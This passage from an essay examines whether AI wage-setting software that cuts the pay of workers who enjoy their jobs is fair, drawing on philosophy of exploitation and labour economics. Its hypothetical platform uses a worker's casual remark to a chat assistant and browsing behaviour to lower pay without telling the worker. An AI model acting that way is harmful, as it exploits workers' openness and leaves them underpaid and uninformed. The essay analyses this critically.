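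Another reply is to count welfare as one thing among several. Anderson describes Cohen's own measure as a mixture of resources, abilities and opportunities for welfare. A's enjoyment would then count, but $8 worth of it wouldn't fully offset $8 of lost pay. This avoids the Tiny Tim problem but is less precise, because nobody has said how much of the pay discount would remain.

### Finding out who enjoys what

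Adjusting pay for enjoyment requires finding out how much each person enjoys their work. One practical reason not to force Sarah into medicine, according to Holbo (2009) in *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe*, is that the government would have to work out "ineffable subjective stuff" about how badly she wanted to garden.

Such inquiries can also humiliate people. *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* (Firth, 2013) quotes an example that the philosopher Jonathan Wolff gave in 1998. To qualify for support, someone who is out of work when jobs are plentiful has to convince officials that they lack the talent for jobs that others get easily. Wolff called this a shameful revelation. Anderson makes a similar point by imagining letters from a "State Equality Board" that tell people they are receiving money because their talents are worth so little to others.

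When applied to pay, the problem falls mainly on people like F. A's love of birdsong is nothing to be ashamed of, but to earn more, F would have to persuade an employer that the work is miserable. A nurse who had to say the same about caring for patients might find it degrading and worry about keeping the job.

Firth replies to Wolff that people feel shame only if they believe they lack something that gives a person value. Committed egalitarians wouldn't believe this about marketable talent, so in their society having to reveal a lack of it wouldn't be shameful. The reply works at least as well for enjoyment, since hardly anyone thinks less of a person who finds bird recordings dull. But it concerns an ideal society, and F doesn't work in one. Wolff concluded in 2010 that applying an ideal theory of equality without much more thought about its effects on people would probably go badly wrong.

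If software inferred enjoyment from behaviour, F would not have to make the confession. But Anderson doesn't think secrecy solves the problem. She argues that self-respecting people would reject principles that treat them as inferior, even if a board applying those principles hid its investigations from them. Secrecy also makes things worse for A, who mentioned the birds to a chat assistant without knowing that the remark would affect anyone's pay.

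Anderson would raise low pay without asking whether individual workers chose their jobs or couldn't get others. Executives couldn't make so many deals if they had to answer their own phones, so the people who answer them contribute to those deals. That contribution is a reason to pay the role better.

### Enjoyment that people have earned

A may love the recordings because A spent years learning to tell one warbler from another. In *The Incoherence of Luck Egalitarianism*, Miller quotes Cohen's 1989 statement that egalitarians aim to eliminate "involuntary disadvantage", meaning disadvantage that doesn't reflect the sufferer's own choices. If a colleague could have learned to enjoy birdsong but chose to do other things, the colleague's smaller reward is not unfair by Cohen's standard. The third premise would then be false, and the discount would take away part of what A gained from that effort.

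Egalitarians can answer that the capacity to become absorbed in birdsong is partly luck. Even if so, the platform would have to separate the luck from the effort, and a record of which tasks A opens first won't help with that. What A gave up to do this work also matters. Carens notes that justice doesn't require extra income for training that society has paid for. If A paid for it, the same reasoning suggests that A has a claim to higher pay. And someone who turned down a better-paid career to work with birds has already given up income for that enjoyment.

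### What an AI negotiator would have to do

A platform that sincerely wanted equal reward would have its software raise some people's pay as well as lower others'. In the opening case, A's pay fell by $6 an hour and no one else's rose. A fair version would give that $6 to people like F, leaving the platform's total wage bill unchanged. The wage bill is therefore a useful test of an employer's motives, because an employer that personalises pay for the sake of equality has no reason to spend less on wages.

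The software would also need to know about people's lives outside work. If A is poorer than F, or has a sick parent to look after, paying A less for a pleasant job could make the two less equal overall. A platform usually can't see this, and many workers wouldn't want it to.

Taxes are better suited to the task, and they let wages keep showing where workers are needed. Holbo argues that if doctors could earn no more than gardeners, people like Sarah wouldn't know when there was a shortage of doctors. To avoid this problem, Carens (1981), in *Equality, Moral Incentives, and the Market*, had proposed keeping the market but distributing income equally, relying on people's sense of duty to keep the system efficient. Holbo doubts that people would respond to wages the same way if they couldn't keep the money. Carens wrote in 1985 that he didn't believe the system could work under existing conditions.

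Even that proposal would not pay A less for enjoying birdsong, because it equalises income regardless of enjoyment. In *An Interpretation and Defense of the Socialist Principle of Distribution*, Carens (2002) later defended the principle "From each according to abilities, to each according to needs". Under that principle, A's love of birds might be a reason to ask A to do that work, but it wouldn't reduce what A needs to live on.

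## The case that personal discounts exploit workers

In the opening case, the platform cuts A's pay by $6 an hour and keeps the money. A critic could call this exploitation even though A accepted the offer and prefers it to any other work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. Ordinary usage seems similar. Jacobin's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026) reports a study in which people on the left and the right agreed that exploitation means using power unjustly to gain at someone else's expense.

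Exploitation in this sense doesn't have to leave anyone worse off. Suppose a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker gains, since the water is worth more to them than the money, but gains less than they would at a fair price. Most philosophers who call such deals exploitative compare them with a fair deal rather than with no deal, so they need a way to tell what a fair deal would be.

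An equal split of the gain is an obvious standard, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it gives the wrong answer in the desert. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the gain from the water, and by this standard would be exploiting the seller. An equal split would also preserve a personal discount. For work worth $19, A, who would accept $12, would get $15.50, while D, who enjoys the birds less and would accept $18, would get $18.50. Anyone who thinks A's enjoyment shouldn't lower A's pay needs a different standard.

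Another worker, N, is just as good as A at identifying birds but doesn't enjoy it. N isn't qualified for the $20 job, and the best other work N can find pays $12.

| | A | N |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in the best alternative | $20 | $12 |
| Enjoyment value of the bird work | $8 | $0 |
| Reservation wage | $12 | $12 |
| Pay plus enjoyment if the platform pays $12 | $20 | $12 |

A platform that paid reservation wages would offer both of them $12.

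### The competitive price as the fair price

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed in 1996 that a fair price is the one a competitive market would produce. Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* (2021) explains the idea with one of Wertheimer's examples. Joe's car is stuck in a snowstorm. Jane would tow it for 50 denarii, and Joe would pay up to 100. If Jane is alone, she can demand 100. If Ann arrives and is also willing to do it for 50, the price falls to 50. Wertheimer regards 50 as a fair price, at which Jane still profits from Joe's bad luck but doesn't take unfair advantage of it.

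In the bird example, competing employers would bid the wage up to $19. By Wertheimer's test, a wage of $12 therefore underpays A and N by $7 each. It doesn't matter that one accepts because they love the work and the other because they have no better option. The market-wide discount passes the test because it would exist under full competition.

John Locke made a similar distinction in 1661. He thought a merchant could justly sell corn for more in a town near famine than in a town with plenty, because the higher price was the market price there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. The just price depended on general supply and demand, not on one buyer's need. A personal discount is like the price charged to the captain, except that the platform may be using A's enthusiasm instead of A's distress.

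The test is practical because nobody has to find out why a worker would accept $12. But it isn't obvious why the competitive price should be fair. Richard thinks Wertheimer's account ultimately rests on efficiency, because at the competitive price no further competition could make one side better off without harming the other. That is a weak foundation, since paying everyone their reservation wage is also efficient, as Varian proved for sellers, even though A and N each get $7 less than the competitive wage. Richard notes the same problem in the snowstorm, where a price of 100 denarii is efficient but still looks exploitative if Jane is the only rescuer. A better defence of the test is that in a competitive market no one can use another person's particular situation to get a better price from them.

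Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, gives counterexamples in both directions to the view that exploitation means departing from the competitive price. A very poor seller who charges a very rich buyer more than the competitive price doesn't seem to exploit the buyer. In an imagined society with many women and few men, a fully competitive market could leave women working long hours raising babies while men earn high salaries for little work. Vrousalis thinks the men would still be exploiting the women. Both examples suggest that exploitation depends partly on the relationship between the two sides, which the price alone doesn't show.

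### Exploitation as domination

In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (2013), Vrousalis describes someone stuck in a pit. A passer-by with a rope could easily pull them out, but offers to do so only if they pay a million euros or sign a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis thinks this is exploitation even if the person is in the pit through their own fault, for instance because they turned down cheap insurance. In his view, the offer is wrong because the passer-by uses power over someone vulnerable to enrich himself. He defines economic exploitation as using someone's economic vulnerability to gain from their labour, and he considers it a form of domination.

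Vrousalis (2019), in *How exploiters dominate*, argues that to dominate someone is to get them to act because of your power over them. An armed robber dominates a walker who hands over money only because of the gun. A doctor also has power over a patient, but if things go well, the patient takes the medicine for the sake of their health, so the doctor doesn't dominate them.

N's case fits this description fairly well. N's only reason to listen to bird recordings is that N needs wages and employers control them. A loves the recordings, which gives A a reason to do the work that doesn't depend on the platform's power. But that doesn't fully explain why A accepts $12 for work worth $19. A accepts $12 because the platform controls access to the paid work and won't offer more.

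One objection is that the platform has no more power over N than over A, because $12 is the reservation wage of each and neither would be worse off if the platform withdrew its $12 offer. Vrousalis answers that power can belong to a group. He imagines three thugs, each too weak to rob a man alone. One of them can still take the man's money because the other two are standing there. Likewise, N can leave any one employer but can't do without all of them, and the others pay no better. A also has to work for somebody, but A's other job pays $20.

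It is less clear whether A is exploited at all. In his 2013 paper, Vrousalis discusses two landowners who would both live decently without working. The one with better land hires the other, who ends up slightly better off, while the employer does no work and keeps most of the product. Vrousalis accepts that this is exploitation, so people can be exploited even when they have a comfortable alternative. He adds that the exploitation of workers may still be more urgent than rich capitalists' exploitation of one another. But in his 2017 review he says that an unfair price is not exploitative if it doesn't leave the person who accepts it at the other's mercy. A can go back to $20 an hour tomorrow, so A isn't at the platform's mercy. On either account, N has a much stronger complaint than A.

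Critics doubt that power is enough to make a deal wrong. The philosopher Richard Arneson points out that someone who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer also profits from a weakness, and this seems wrong only if the price is unfair. If he is right, the domination account still needs something like Wertheimer's price, and the two can be combined. A and N are each $7 short of that price, and how much this matters depends on their alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that unfair deals deserve more concern when they affect people who can't meet their basic needs.

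### Using someone's devotion against them

Ruth Sample argued in 2003 that exploiters fail to respect the value of the people they deal with. She lists three ways they do this: neglecting what someone needs for their well-being, taking advantage of an injustice they have suffered, and treating some part of them as a commodity when it shouldn't be.

Whether the discount exploits N depends on N's circumstances. If $12 an hour doesn't cover N's basic needs, the platform is treating those needs as a chance to save money. If N lacks qualifications because N was unfairly denied an education, the platform is also profiting from an injustice. A can't make either complaint, because A could earn $20 and has suffered no injustice.

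A's best complaint under this account is that the platform has turned A's love of birdsong into a commodity by putting a figure on it and deducting that figure from A's pay. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sample later acknowledged that improper commodification doesn't lead to exploitation on its own, and treated it as a typical result of some earlier vulnerability. A's complaint therefore depends on whether devotion is a vulnerability.

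Taking advantage of someone's love can be exploitation. Vrousalis tells of Charlotte, who gives away everything she has to impress Werther. He doesn't love her, but he enjoys the attention and keeps the gifts. Charlotte consents freely and knows what she is doing, but Vrousalis still thinks Werther exploits her. Wertheimer discusses a marriage in which the husband leaves an unfair share of the housework to his wife, and Richard suggests that her love for him makes his behaviour worse. In both cases, one person's love makes it hard for them to protect their own interests, and the other takes advantage of this.

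A's case is milder because A is devoted to birds, not to the platform, and the platform hasn't encouraged an affection that it doesn't return. A can also leave without betraying anyone, and can listen to birds for free at the weekend. A care worker who stays in a low-paid job because a particular patient depends on her is more like Charlotte. If software predicted that she would never abandon the patient and cut her pay accordingly, it would be using her concern for someone else to keep her in the job. Her low reservation wage might not reflect enjoyment of the work.

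Vrousalis's domination account offers a more general test: people act respectfully when they could give their real reasons openly, without anyone having cause for shame or guilt. An employer could tell applicants that bird identification pays $1 less than dull work because it is worth $1 less to customers. It would be more awkward to tell A, "We pay your colleague $6 more because you told us you love this." A might accept that explanation, as some people would. But if the platform would prefer that A not hear it, the platform has reason to doubt that its offer is respectful.

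### If hiring nobody is permissible

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski's work on sweatshops is the best-known defence of low but mutually beneficial wages. He considers a multinational company that makes unusually high profits from sweatshop labour and could easily pay more. He finds it odd to blame this company, because it helps its workers more than do companies that never open a factory in a poor country, which nobody blames.

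This reasoning relies on the non-worseness claim. According to this claim, if one side has a right not to deal with the other, then a deal that benefits both, that both consent to and that harms no one else cannot be worse than no deal. The platform doesn't have to hire A. If it hires A at $13, A is $1 an hour better off than in the neutral job. So if not hiring A would have been fine, the claim implies that hiring A at $13 isn't wrong either.

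Vrousalis answers with a version of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The grasshopper sang all summer and now needs shelter. The ant can do nothing, which leaves the ant with 10 units of well-being and the grasshopper with 1. It can offer shelter in return for sweatshop labour, which gives them 12 and 2. Or it can simply share its shelter at no cost, which gives them 10 and 3. One can leave open whether the ant has to help and still think that, if it does help, it shouldn't choose the sweatshop. The platform's options have the same structure:

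| Platform's choice | Platform's hourly gain | A's pay plus enjoyment | N's pay plus enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not hire | $0 | $20 | $12 |
| Hires at $13 | $6 | $21 | $13 |
| Hires at $19 | $0 | $27 | $19 |

On this view, the platform may decline to hire A, but if it hires A, it should offer fair terms. A real business needs some profit, so it may be fair to pay a little less than $19. The argument requires only that some fairer wage would leave the platform no worse off than if it hadn't hired A.

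Defenders of the claim can reply that this avoids the hard case, in which the platform would rather hire nobody than pay a fair wage. Calling the $13 offer wrong then seems to recommend an outcome that is worse for everyone. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, the philosopher David Faraci defends what he calls the reasonable view, that an offer can be wrong even though outsiders should allow it because stopping it would do more harm than good. People who hold this view can criticise the platform without wanting to ban the offer.

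The hard case also probably doesn't describe A. The platform normally pays $19 and needs someone to identify the birds, so if it couldn't offer A $13, it would probably offer the normal rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a reason for interfering with a monopolist, who may offer a reasonable price if the outrageous one is forbidden. Even where a ban on personal pay would cost people jobs, the workers might lose little. The single employer hires C and D only if it can set personal wages, and they gain no surplus from the work. By the measure the non-worseness claim uses, they would be no worse off if it never hired them.

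Wertheimer rejected the non-worseness claim for a different reason, which Richard draws from the marriage example. The husband's freedom not to marry doesn't make the unequal marriage acceptable. Married people owe each other more than strangers do, so the unequal marriage should be compared with a fair one. Some philosophers think employment creates similar duties. If so, a platform that has employed A for months can't defend a pay cut by saying it never had to hire A. The argument is weaker for a single task between strangers.

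Someone who accepts the non-worseness claim could still hold that paying N $13 is wrong, and conclude that leaving N with $12 is wrong too because it is no better. That is plausible if N is struggling and the platform could easily help, but it is hard to believe about A, since nobody has a duty to rescue A from a tolerable job at $20 an hour.

### Equal pay for equal work

A can also object to the $13 offer because a colleague who does the same work equally well gets $19. This objection to unequal pay is separate from the claim that A is exploited. If the platform paid A $19 and the colleague $25, A would get the full competitive wage but could still ask why the colleague gets more. If the platform instead cut everyone's pay to $13, pay would be equal, but more people would be exploited by Wertheimer's test.

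In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, makes this complaint central to her moral case against personalised wages. Her term "algorithmic wage discrimination" means using detailed data about individual workers to pay them different hourly wages for broadly similar work. She argues that this practice violates the spirit of equal-pay laws, although those laws mainly concern differences between groups such as men and women.

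To apply the principle, we need to say what makes work equal. People usually accept that someone can earn more for skill, output, night shifts or danger. These all concern what the worker gives the employer or what the job demands. A's enjoyment is different, because A gives the platform exactly what the colleague does. If enjoyment made A more careful or accurate, that would be a reason to pay A more.

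Employers already depart from equal pay, for example by giving a raise to someone with a better offer elsewhere. Many people find this acceptable, or at least unavoidable. A strict rule would forbid it, and might leave useful work undone because the employer couldn't pay one person more without paying everyone more. Paying people what they add to output can also conflict with equal pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if each new worker adds less than the one before, early recruits contribute more than late ones who do identical tasks. So equal pay is probably best understood as a strong presumption, which an employer can override by giving a good reason. The need to match another offer explains why the colleague earns more than A, but a discount for enjoying the work makes A give up pay for something that costs the platform nothing.

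Personal pay can also widen gaps between groups. In *The House Always Wins*, Dubal cites research by Uber's economists that found women drivers earned about 7% less than men and attributed the gap partly to compensating differentials. She blames Uber's pay structure, which rewards driving in certain places and at certain speeds. Discounts for enjoyment could have a similar effect. If women in some occupation expressed more attachment to it than men did, software could lower their average pay without recording anyone's sex.

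### Information given for another purpose

The platform based its offer on the order in which A opened recordings and on a friendly remark A made to the chat assistant. A wasn't thinking about pay at either time, and even someone who thought $13 was a fair wage could object to the platform using this information to set the offer.

Employers have always watched how people work and used what they saw to decide on bonuses or promotions. But workers generally expect enthusiasm to count in their favour, and a personal discount uses it to lower their pay. Dubal quotes the employment-law scholar Matthew Bodie, who writes of workers that "the more data they provide, the more powerful their employers become". A has given the platform a bargaining advantage and got nothing in return.

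A agreed to the deal without knowing that the colleague gets $19 or that the remark about birds lowered the offer. With that knowledge, A might have held out for more. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that in many standard examples of exploitation there is good reason to think both sides' consent is valid, and that those deals aren't wrong if valid consent makes a deal permissible. A defender of the platform may say the same of A's deal, since A has a decent alternative and really does want the work. But Vrousalis describes valid consent as free, rational and informed, and A's consent is not fully informed.

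A deal can be fair even when one side knows more than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that universities charge students for knowledge they lack, and nobody objects to that in itself. The platform's advantage is harder to defend because it consists of information about A, which A provided without knowing how it would be used.

Telling workers in advance would answer part of the objection, but consent to the monitoring would mean little if refusing meant losing the work. Dubal doubts that transparency rules can solve these problems and favours a ban that workers can't waive. Paying people less when they speak openly about their work also discourages trust and good faith. Vrousalis observes that acting in good faith towards others can make a person vulnerable, and that it would be a mistake to discourage it.

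### Dubal and Teachout on personalised wages

Dubal bases her wider case on fieldwork among ride-hail drivers, many of whom compared their pay to gambling. She argues that nobody should have to bear a gambler's uncertainty as a condition of work. She also appeals to an older idea, which she calls calculative fairness, that employers should work out wages in a way workers can follow. In the early twentieth century, the United States Supreme Court upheld rules that stopped mines that paid by weight from screening the coal first and paying only for what was left. A platform does something similar when it advertises one rate and then runs each worker's history through a model before making an offer, because the worker can't see what the model took off.

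Dubal reports that Zephyr Teachout, another law professor, distinguishes five kinds of personalised wage: pay tied to close monitoring of output, game-like incentives, rewards for healthy or otherwise approved habits, pay that follows demand, and experiments to find which wages get the most work for the money. A's discount is closest to the experiments. Teachout argues that Uber drivers' experience is a preview of how large employers will set wages. A's position depends on having a $20 job to go to, and if the employer offering that job also began to personalise pay, it might no longer offer A $20.

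Some of these arguments apply less to a well-off enthusiast such as A. Dubal is mainly concerned with people who depend on the work, many of them immigrants and members of racial minorities. A isn't gambling if the rate stays at $13, and can leave without hardship. The objection to secrecy does apply, although the platform could meet it by explaining how it set the rate. The pay would still be unequal, and the platform would still be using A's own behaviour to bargain against A. These are real complaints, but they concern an unfair deal over work A would happily do, while N's ability to pay the rent may depend on the same wage.

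The platform may not know which of the two it is dealing with. Vrousalis describes a poor man who has to sell his only valuable possession, an expensive coat, to buy food. The buyer mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire and offers very little, and the man accepts because he is hungry. Vrousalis thinks the buyer exploits him without knowing it. Benjamin Ferguson, another philosopher of exploitation, would call this exploitation only if the buyer believed, or should have believed, that his gain wronged the seller. Software that takes N's quick acceptance for enthusiasm makes the same mistake as the buyer, and a company that uses it without checking for people like N could hardly say it had no reason to suspect that it was wronging them.

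## Whether enjoyable work already pays less

In most wage records, pleasant jobs don't pay less than unpleasant jobs that need the same skills. Mas, who reviewed decades of this research in 2025, finds that jobs with better amenities tend to pay more. This is evidence against one way defenders of personal discounts can answer the charge of exploitation. They can say that people have always given up pay for pleasant work, and that an AI negotiator that offers A $13 is only making the market's rough adjustment more precise.

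This pattern alone doesn't refute the defenders, because pleasant work can appear to pay more even when everyone who does it has taken a pay cut.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose an experienced worker can earn $30 an hour in a dull job or $27 in a pleasant one, while a beginner can earn $18 or $15. The experienced worker can afford to give up $3 and takes the pleasant job. The beginner needs the money and takes the dull one. Anyone who compared their wages would conclude that pleasant work pays $9 more, although it would pay either of them $3 less. Researchers can correct for schooling and experience, but wage records leave out much of the ability that employers reward.

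The other complication is that looking for work is slow and costly. In Rosen's model, people compare every job and take the best one, but in practice someone may stay for years in a job that is worse in every respect than one across town. In a 1998 model by Hwang, Mortensen and Reed, which Mas sets out, a firm that can provide good conditions cheaply earns more from each person it hires, so it wants more staff and attracts them with a better job overall. Profitable firms may also share their gains with staff, or pay extra so that fewer people leave. Good pay and good conditions can therefore go together.

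The two explanations have different implications for the defenders' claim. If ability explains the pattern, the experienced worker already gives up $3 an hour in wages for pleasant work, and an AI negotiator would be adjusting that amount. If slow job search explains it, many people in pleasant jobs have given up no wages, and lowering their pay because they enjoy the work would impose a new loss.

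### The poor record of wage regressions

Economists have usually looked for compensating differentials with wage regressions, which estimate how pay varies with one feature of a job while holding other recorded features fixed. Mas concludes that this method has generally failed to produce reliable estimates of what workers want. Many results have the wrong sign or an implausible size. According to Lavetti, following the same people over time reduced errors from unrecorded ability but drew attention to errors from obstacles to changing jobs and from people's reasons for changing them.

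Research on dangerous work shows how unstable the results can be. Mas describes a 2018 study by Lavetti and Schmutte, who had detailed employment records and a complete count of workplace deaths. At first, one more death a year per 1,000 full-time workers was associated with about 16% lower pay, which would imply that workers accept less pay for more danger. After the researchers controlled for schooling, occupation, industry and similar factors, it was associated with about 32% higher pay. The figure fell to about 4% when they also compared the same workers in different jobs, then rose to about 19% when they accounted for differences between employers. They attribute the drop to 4% to workers getting both safer work and better pay as they move up in the labour market.

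Wage records are unlikely to settle whether enjoyable work pays less, because nobody records enjoyment and the effect of fatal risk on pay is unsettled even though governments count deaths. Wage records can also miss a discount that employers take outside wages. Lee and Taylor studied American factories after random safety inspections and found that as much as 40% of what workers gave up for greater safety came out of fringe benefits instead of wages.

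Sudden changes in working conditions provide somewhat better evidence. When Germany banned indoor smoking, the daily earnings of people with small part-time jobs in bars and restaurants fell by 2.5%. Mas considers this one of the rare studies of its kind that fit the theory. The result partly supports the defenders, since pay fell when the work became more pleasant, but the drop was market-wide and not based on how much each worker enjoyed the job.

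### What people say they would give up

Mas counts 40% of American job moves as going to lower-paying firms, but that figure doesn't show how much pay anyone gave up or what they got in return. Someone who joins such a firm in a more senior role may earn more. To put a price on an amenity, researchers need to vary the pay of jobs at random and see which ones people choose.

Mas and Pallais (2016), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, measured how much pay applicants would give up for different working arrangements during real hiring for a national call centre. Applicants chose between a nine-to-five office job and an alternative, such as working from home, with a random difference in pay. Mas reports that on average they would give up 8% of pay to work from home and 20% to avoid irregular hours set by the employer. They would give up nothing, on average, to choose their own hours.

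Tastes varied widely around these averages. Only about 10% of workers had home-working jobs at the time, and Mas and Pallais estimated that the marginal worker valued the arrangement at 21% of pay. In Rosen's model, home-working jobs should then have paid 21% less, but a wage regression found that they paid about 10% more. Mas's explanation is that productive firms, which hire more skilled people and pay better, are also more likely to offer home working.

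Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, covered a wider range of amenities. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,815 American workers aged 25 to 71. Each worker made ten choices between two hypothetical jobs, most of them modelled on the worker's own. Pay always differed between the two jobs, and so did two other features picked at random. The choices imply these average values:

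| Working condition | Value as a share of pay |
|---|---|
| Moderate instead of heavy physical activity | 14.9% |
| Mostly sitting instead of heavy physical activity | 12.0% |
| Setting one's own schedule | 9.0% |
| Working alone instead of in a team that is judged as a whole | 8.4% |
| Training in skills that are useful elsewhere | 5.1% |
| A relaxed instead of a fast pace | 4.4% |
| The option to work from home | 4.1% |
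| Frequent instead of occasional chances to benefit society | 3.9% |
| Choosing how to do the work | 3.8% |

Workers valued moving from the worst combination of working conditions to the best, which included 20 days of paid leave, at 56% of pay. But when Maestas and colleagues ran a conventional wage regression on the same workers' actual jobs, it often linked amenities to higher pay, even though workers would accept lower pay to get them.

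These choices were hypothetical, but some evidence suggests that such answers reflect people's real preferences. Mas and Pallais estimated the value of working from home at 8.4% from a survey and 7.8% from real applicants. Maestas and colleagues found that people whose jobs already had an amenity valued it more than people whose jobs didn't, as one would expect if workers look for jobs with the amenities they like.

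### Why the estimates may be too high

More recent research casts doubt on what these choices measure. In *Job Ads as Signals*, Adrjan, Balgová and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a benefit with a fixed price, a German public transport pass that anyone can buy for €63 a month. They asked 6,000 workers to choose between hypothetical jobs, some of which included the pass. A worker has to earn about €100 before tax to buy the pass, yet workers who knew the price chose as if it were worth more than €200.

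A second experiment suggested a reason. People who saw the pass in a job advertisement were also more likely to expect other benefits, such as a company pension. Mentioning home working changed all ten other beliefs about the job that the researchers measured, including how stressful it would be. A worker who seems to give up 8% of pay to work from home may therefore be giving up some of that pay because they expect the job to be calmer.

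Researchers often tell people to assume that the jobs are otherwise identical, as Maestas and colleagues did, but Adrjan and colleagues found that a similar instruction made no discernible difference. The estimate for a single amenity can be too high or too low, because people also expect better-paid jobs to be more stressful. But adding up separate estimates probably counts some benefits more than once, so the 56% figure is likely to be too high.

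### Firms that are better in both respects

Asking workers about whole firms avoids part of this problem, because their answers should reflect everything they expect from a firm. For *Firm Pay, Amenities, and Inequality*, Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026) surveyed German workers and linked their answers to official employment records. The workers ranked hypothetical offers, with randomly varied wages, from real firms they would consider joining. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Firm pay, amenities, and inequality*, more than 2,000 full-time workers took part, and they chose the lower-paid offer 35% of the time. The difference in amenities between the most and least attractive firms was worth about a third of pay.

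If firms lowered pay to offset these amenities, the firms with the most attractive amenities would tend to pay less. Caldwell and colleagues found that high-wage firms had amenities at least as good as other firms'. Counting amenities as part of pay made the inequality between firms about 20% larger. Differences in workers' ability are a less convincing explanation here, because the study compares what firms add to pay, not just the wages of different people. In *Show Me the Amenity*, Sockin (2021) used US workers' descriptions of their jobs to measure fifty amenities and similarly found that higher-paying firms offered better ones. A third of the amenities affected job satisfaction more than pay did.

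The German workers also disagreed about which firms were attractive. Altiorem reports a correlation of 0.27 between men's and women's valuations, and 0.23 between those of workers with and without a college education, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Because workers differ this much, an employer would benefit from estimating each worker's preferences.

Other research suggests that some groups do accept lower pay in exchange for amenities. Morchio and Moser (2025), in *The Gender Pay Gap*, built a model of the Brazilian labour market in which compensating differentials explain half of the pay gap between men and women. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* attributes up to two-thirds of the American gender pay gap to workers trading pay for amenities. It finds that these trade-offs explain less of the gap for Black workers and people from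 poorer backgrounds, who have more trouble getting well-paid jobs. The amount of pay that workers give up for amenities therefore seems to vary between groups.

### Enjoyment of the work itself

Much of this evidence has little to do with enjoying the work. This is especially true of fringe benefits such as health insurance and pensions, which together with paid leave make up about 30% of what American employers spend on their workers. An employer that provides insurance has to pay for it and may recover the cost through lower wages, but A's pleasure in birdsong adds no such cost. In the survey by Maestas and colleagues, ten days of paid leave was worth 16.4% of pay, more than any working condition in the table, but people can want time off whether or not they enjoy their job.

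In that survey, the job features closest to enjoyment were choosing how to do the work and having frequent chances to benefit society. Workers valued each at just under 4% of pay, or about 80 cents on a $20 wage. In the bird case, A values the enjoyment at $8, which would be 40% of that wage, so A is unusually keen. College graduates in the survey valued choosing how to do their work at 5.8% of pay, while people with no college education placed almost no value on it.

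The best evidence that people accept less for work they care about comes from a study of biologists. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) held ability fixed by comparing job offers that the same person had received at the same time. Offers with more room for science, such as the freedom to pursue and publish research, came with lower pay, even when he left out academic jobs. Comparing offers across different people hid this discount, because the candidates employers most wanted were offered both higher pay and more room for science. But the result doesn't imply that employers offered less to the biologists who loved research most.

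*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) found a larger effect among freelancers. Burbano hired people online for short jobs and told only some of them about the employer's social responsibility. On Elance, where freelancers set their own prices, those who received the message bid 44% less for the same job. In an earlier experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for very small tasks, the message had only a marginal effect on average, but it eliminated the extra pay that the best performers otherwise wanted. *Can companies pay less by doing good*, a summary of this research, describes how firms can benefit from good deeds "by paying workers less".

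It is unclear how much of the 44% reflects a wish to do meaningful work. In Burbano's survey, workers in the first experiment seemed to take the message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. A freelancer who has had trouble with clients might accept much lower pay for that assurance without enjoying the task any more. The freelancers also chose to bid less, and a freelancer who loves a job can still bid the usual price.

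Mas cites a study by Park in which the median worker would give up 4.5% of pay to work with a friend, and another by Krueger and Schkade that found sociable people more often in jobs with a lot of human contact. The second finding suggests that people find work that suits them, but it doesn't show that they accept lower pay for it. When Tsao compared teaching with teachers' next-best jobs, the other jobs tended to pay less and have better amenities overall, so teachers appear to get extra pay for putting up with worse conditions. None of these studies measures how much pay people would give up because they like the task, which is the figure an AI negotiator would need.

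### What a personal discount would take

Defenders can fairly say that pleasant work sometimes pays less, as it did for the biologists and the German bar staff, and that differences in ability may hide the same discount in many other jobs. But, as in the bird example, this discount doesn't rise with each person's enjoyment. The experienced worker gives up $3 an hour for the pleasant job. If that worker's enjoyment is worth $10 an hour, a full personal discount would take the other $7.

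If the pleasant job is at one of the firms that offer both good conditions and good pay, it may also pay $30. The worker then gives up no pay for the enjoyment, and a full personal discount would cut their pay by the whole $10. In both cases, the worker loses money they now keep. The claim that an AI negotiator only makes the market more precise would be true if wages already roughly followed each person's tastes, but none of this evidence suggests that they do.

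Most people might give up only a little pay. The average wage in the survey by Maestas and colleagues was $29.92 an hour, so giving up 3.9% of it for frequent chances to benefit society comes to about $1.17 an hour. An employer would gain most from the few people who would give up far more than that, and it would need information about individuals to find them.

Mas notes that companies already use the same kind of choice survey to design benefit packages, and asks whether this lets them take more of the workers' surplus. With accurate answers, employers would no longer have to guess what a package is worth to their staff, and could offer just enough to leave them "at the point of indifference". Staff who suspect this can be careful about how they answer, but an AI negotiator could learn A's preferences without asking, by watching which recordings A opens first.

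## Whether behaviour can tell enjoyment from need

A opens the bird recordings first, which looks like good evidence that A enjoys them. But the platform also deals with people like N, who is just as good at the work but doesn't enjoy it, and whose best alternative is a $12 job. If the software wrongly classifies N as enjoying the work, it will lower N's pay because of enjoyment N doesn't get, and N already had a stronger complaint than A.

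### What accepting an offer reveals

Both A and N accept $12 an hour. *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (Horton and Chilton, 2010) explains that an employer learns very little from this. Taking a job shows only that its pay and other benefits, less its drawbacks, are worth at least as much to the worker as their next best option. A weighs $12 of pay and $8 of enjoyment against a $20 alternative, while N weighs $12 of pay against a $12 alternative. Software given only the $12 and the acceptance can't work out how much a worker enjoys the job or what their alternative is worth.

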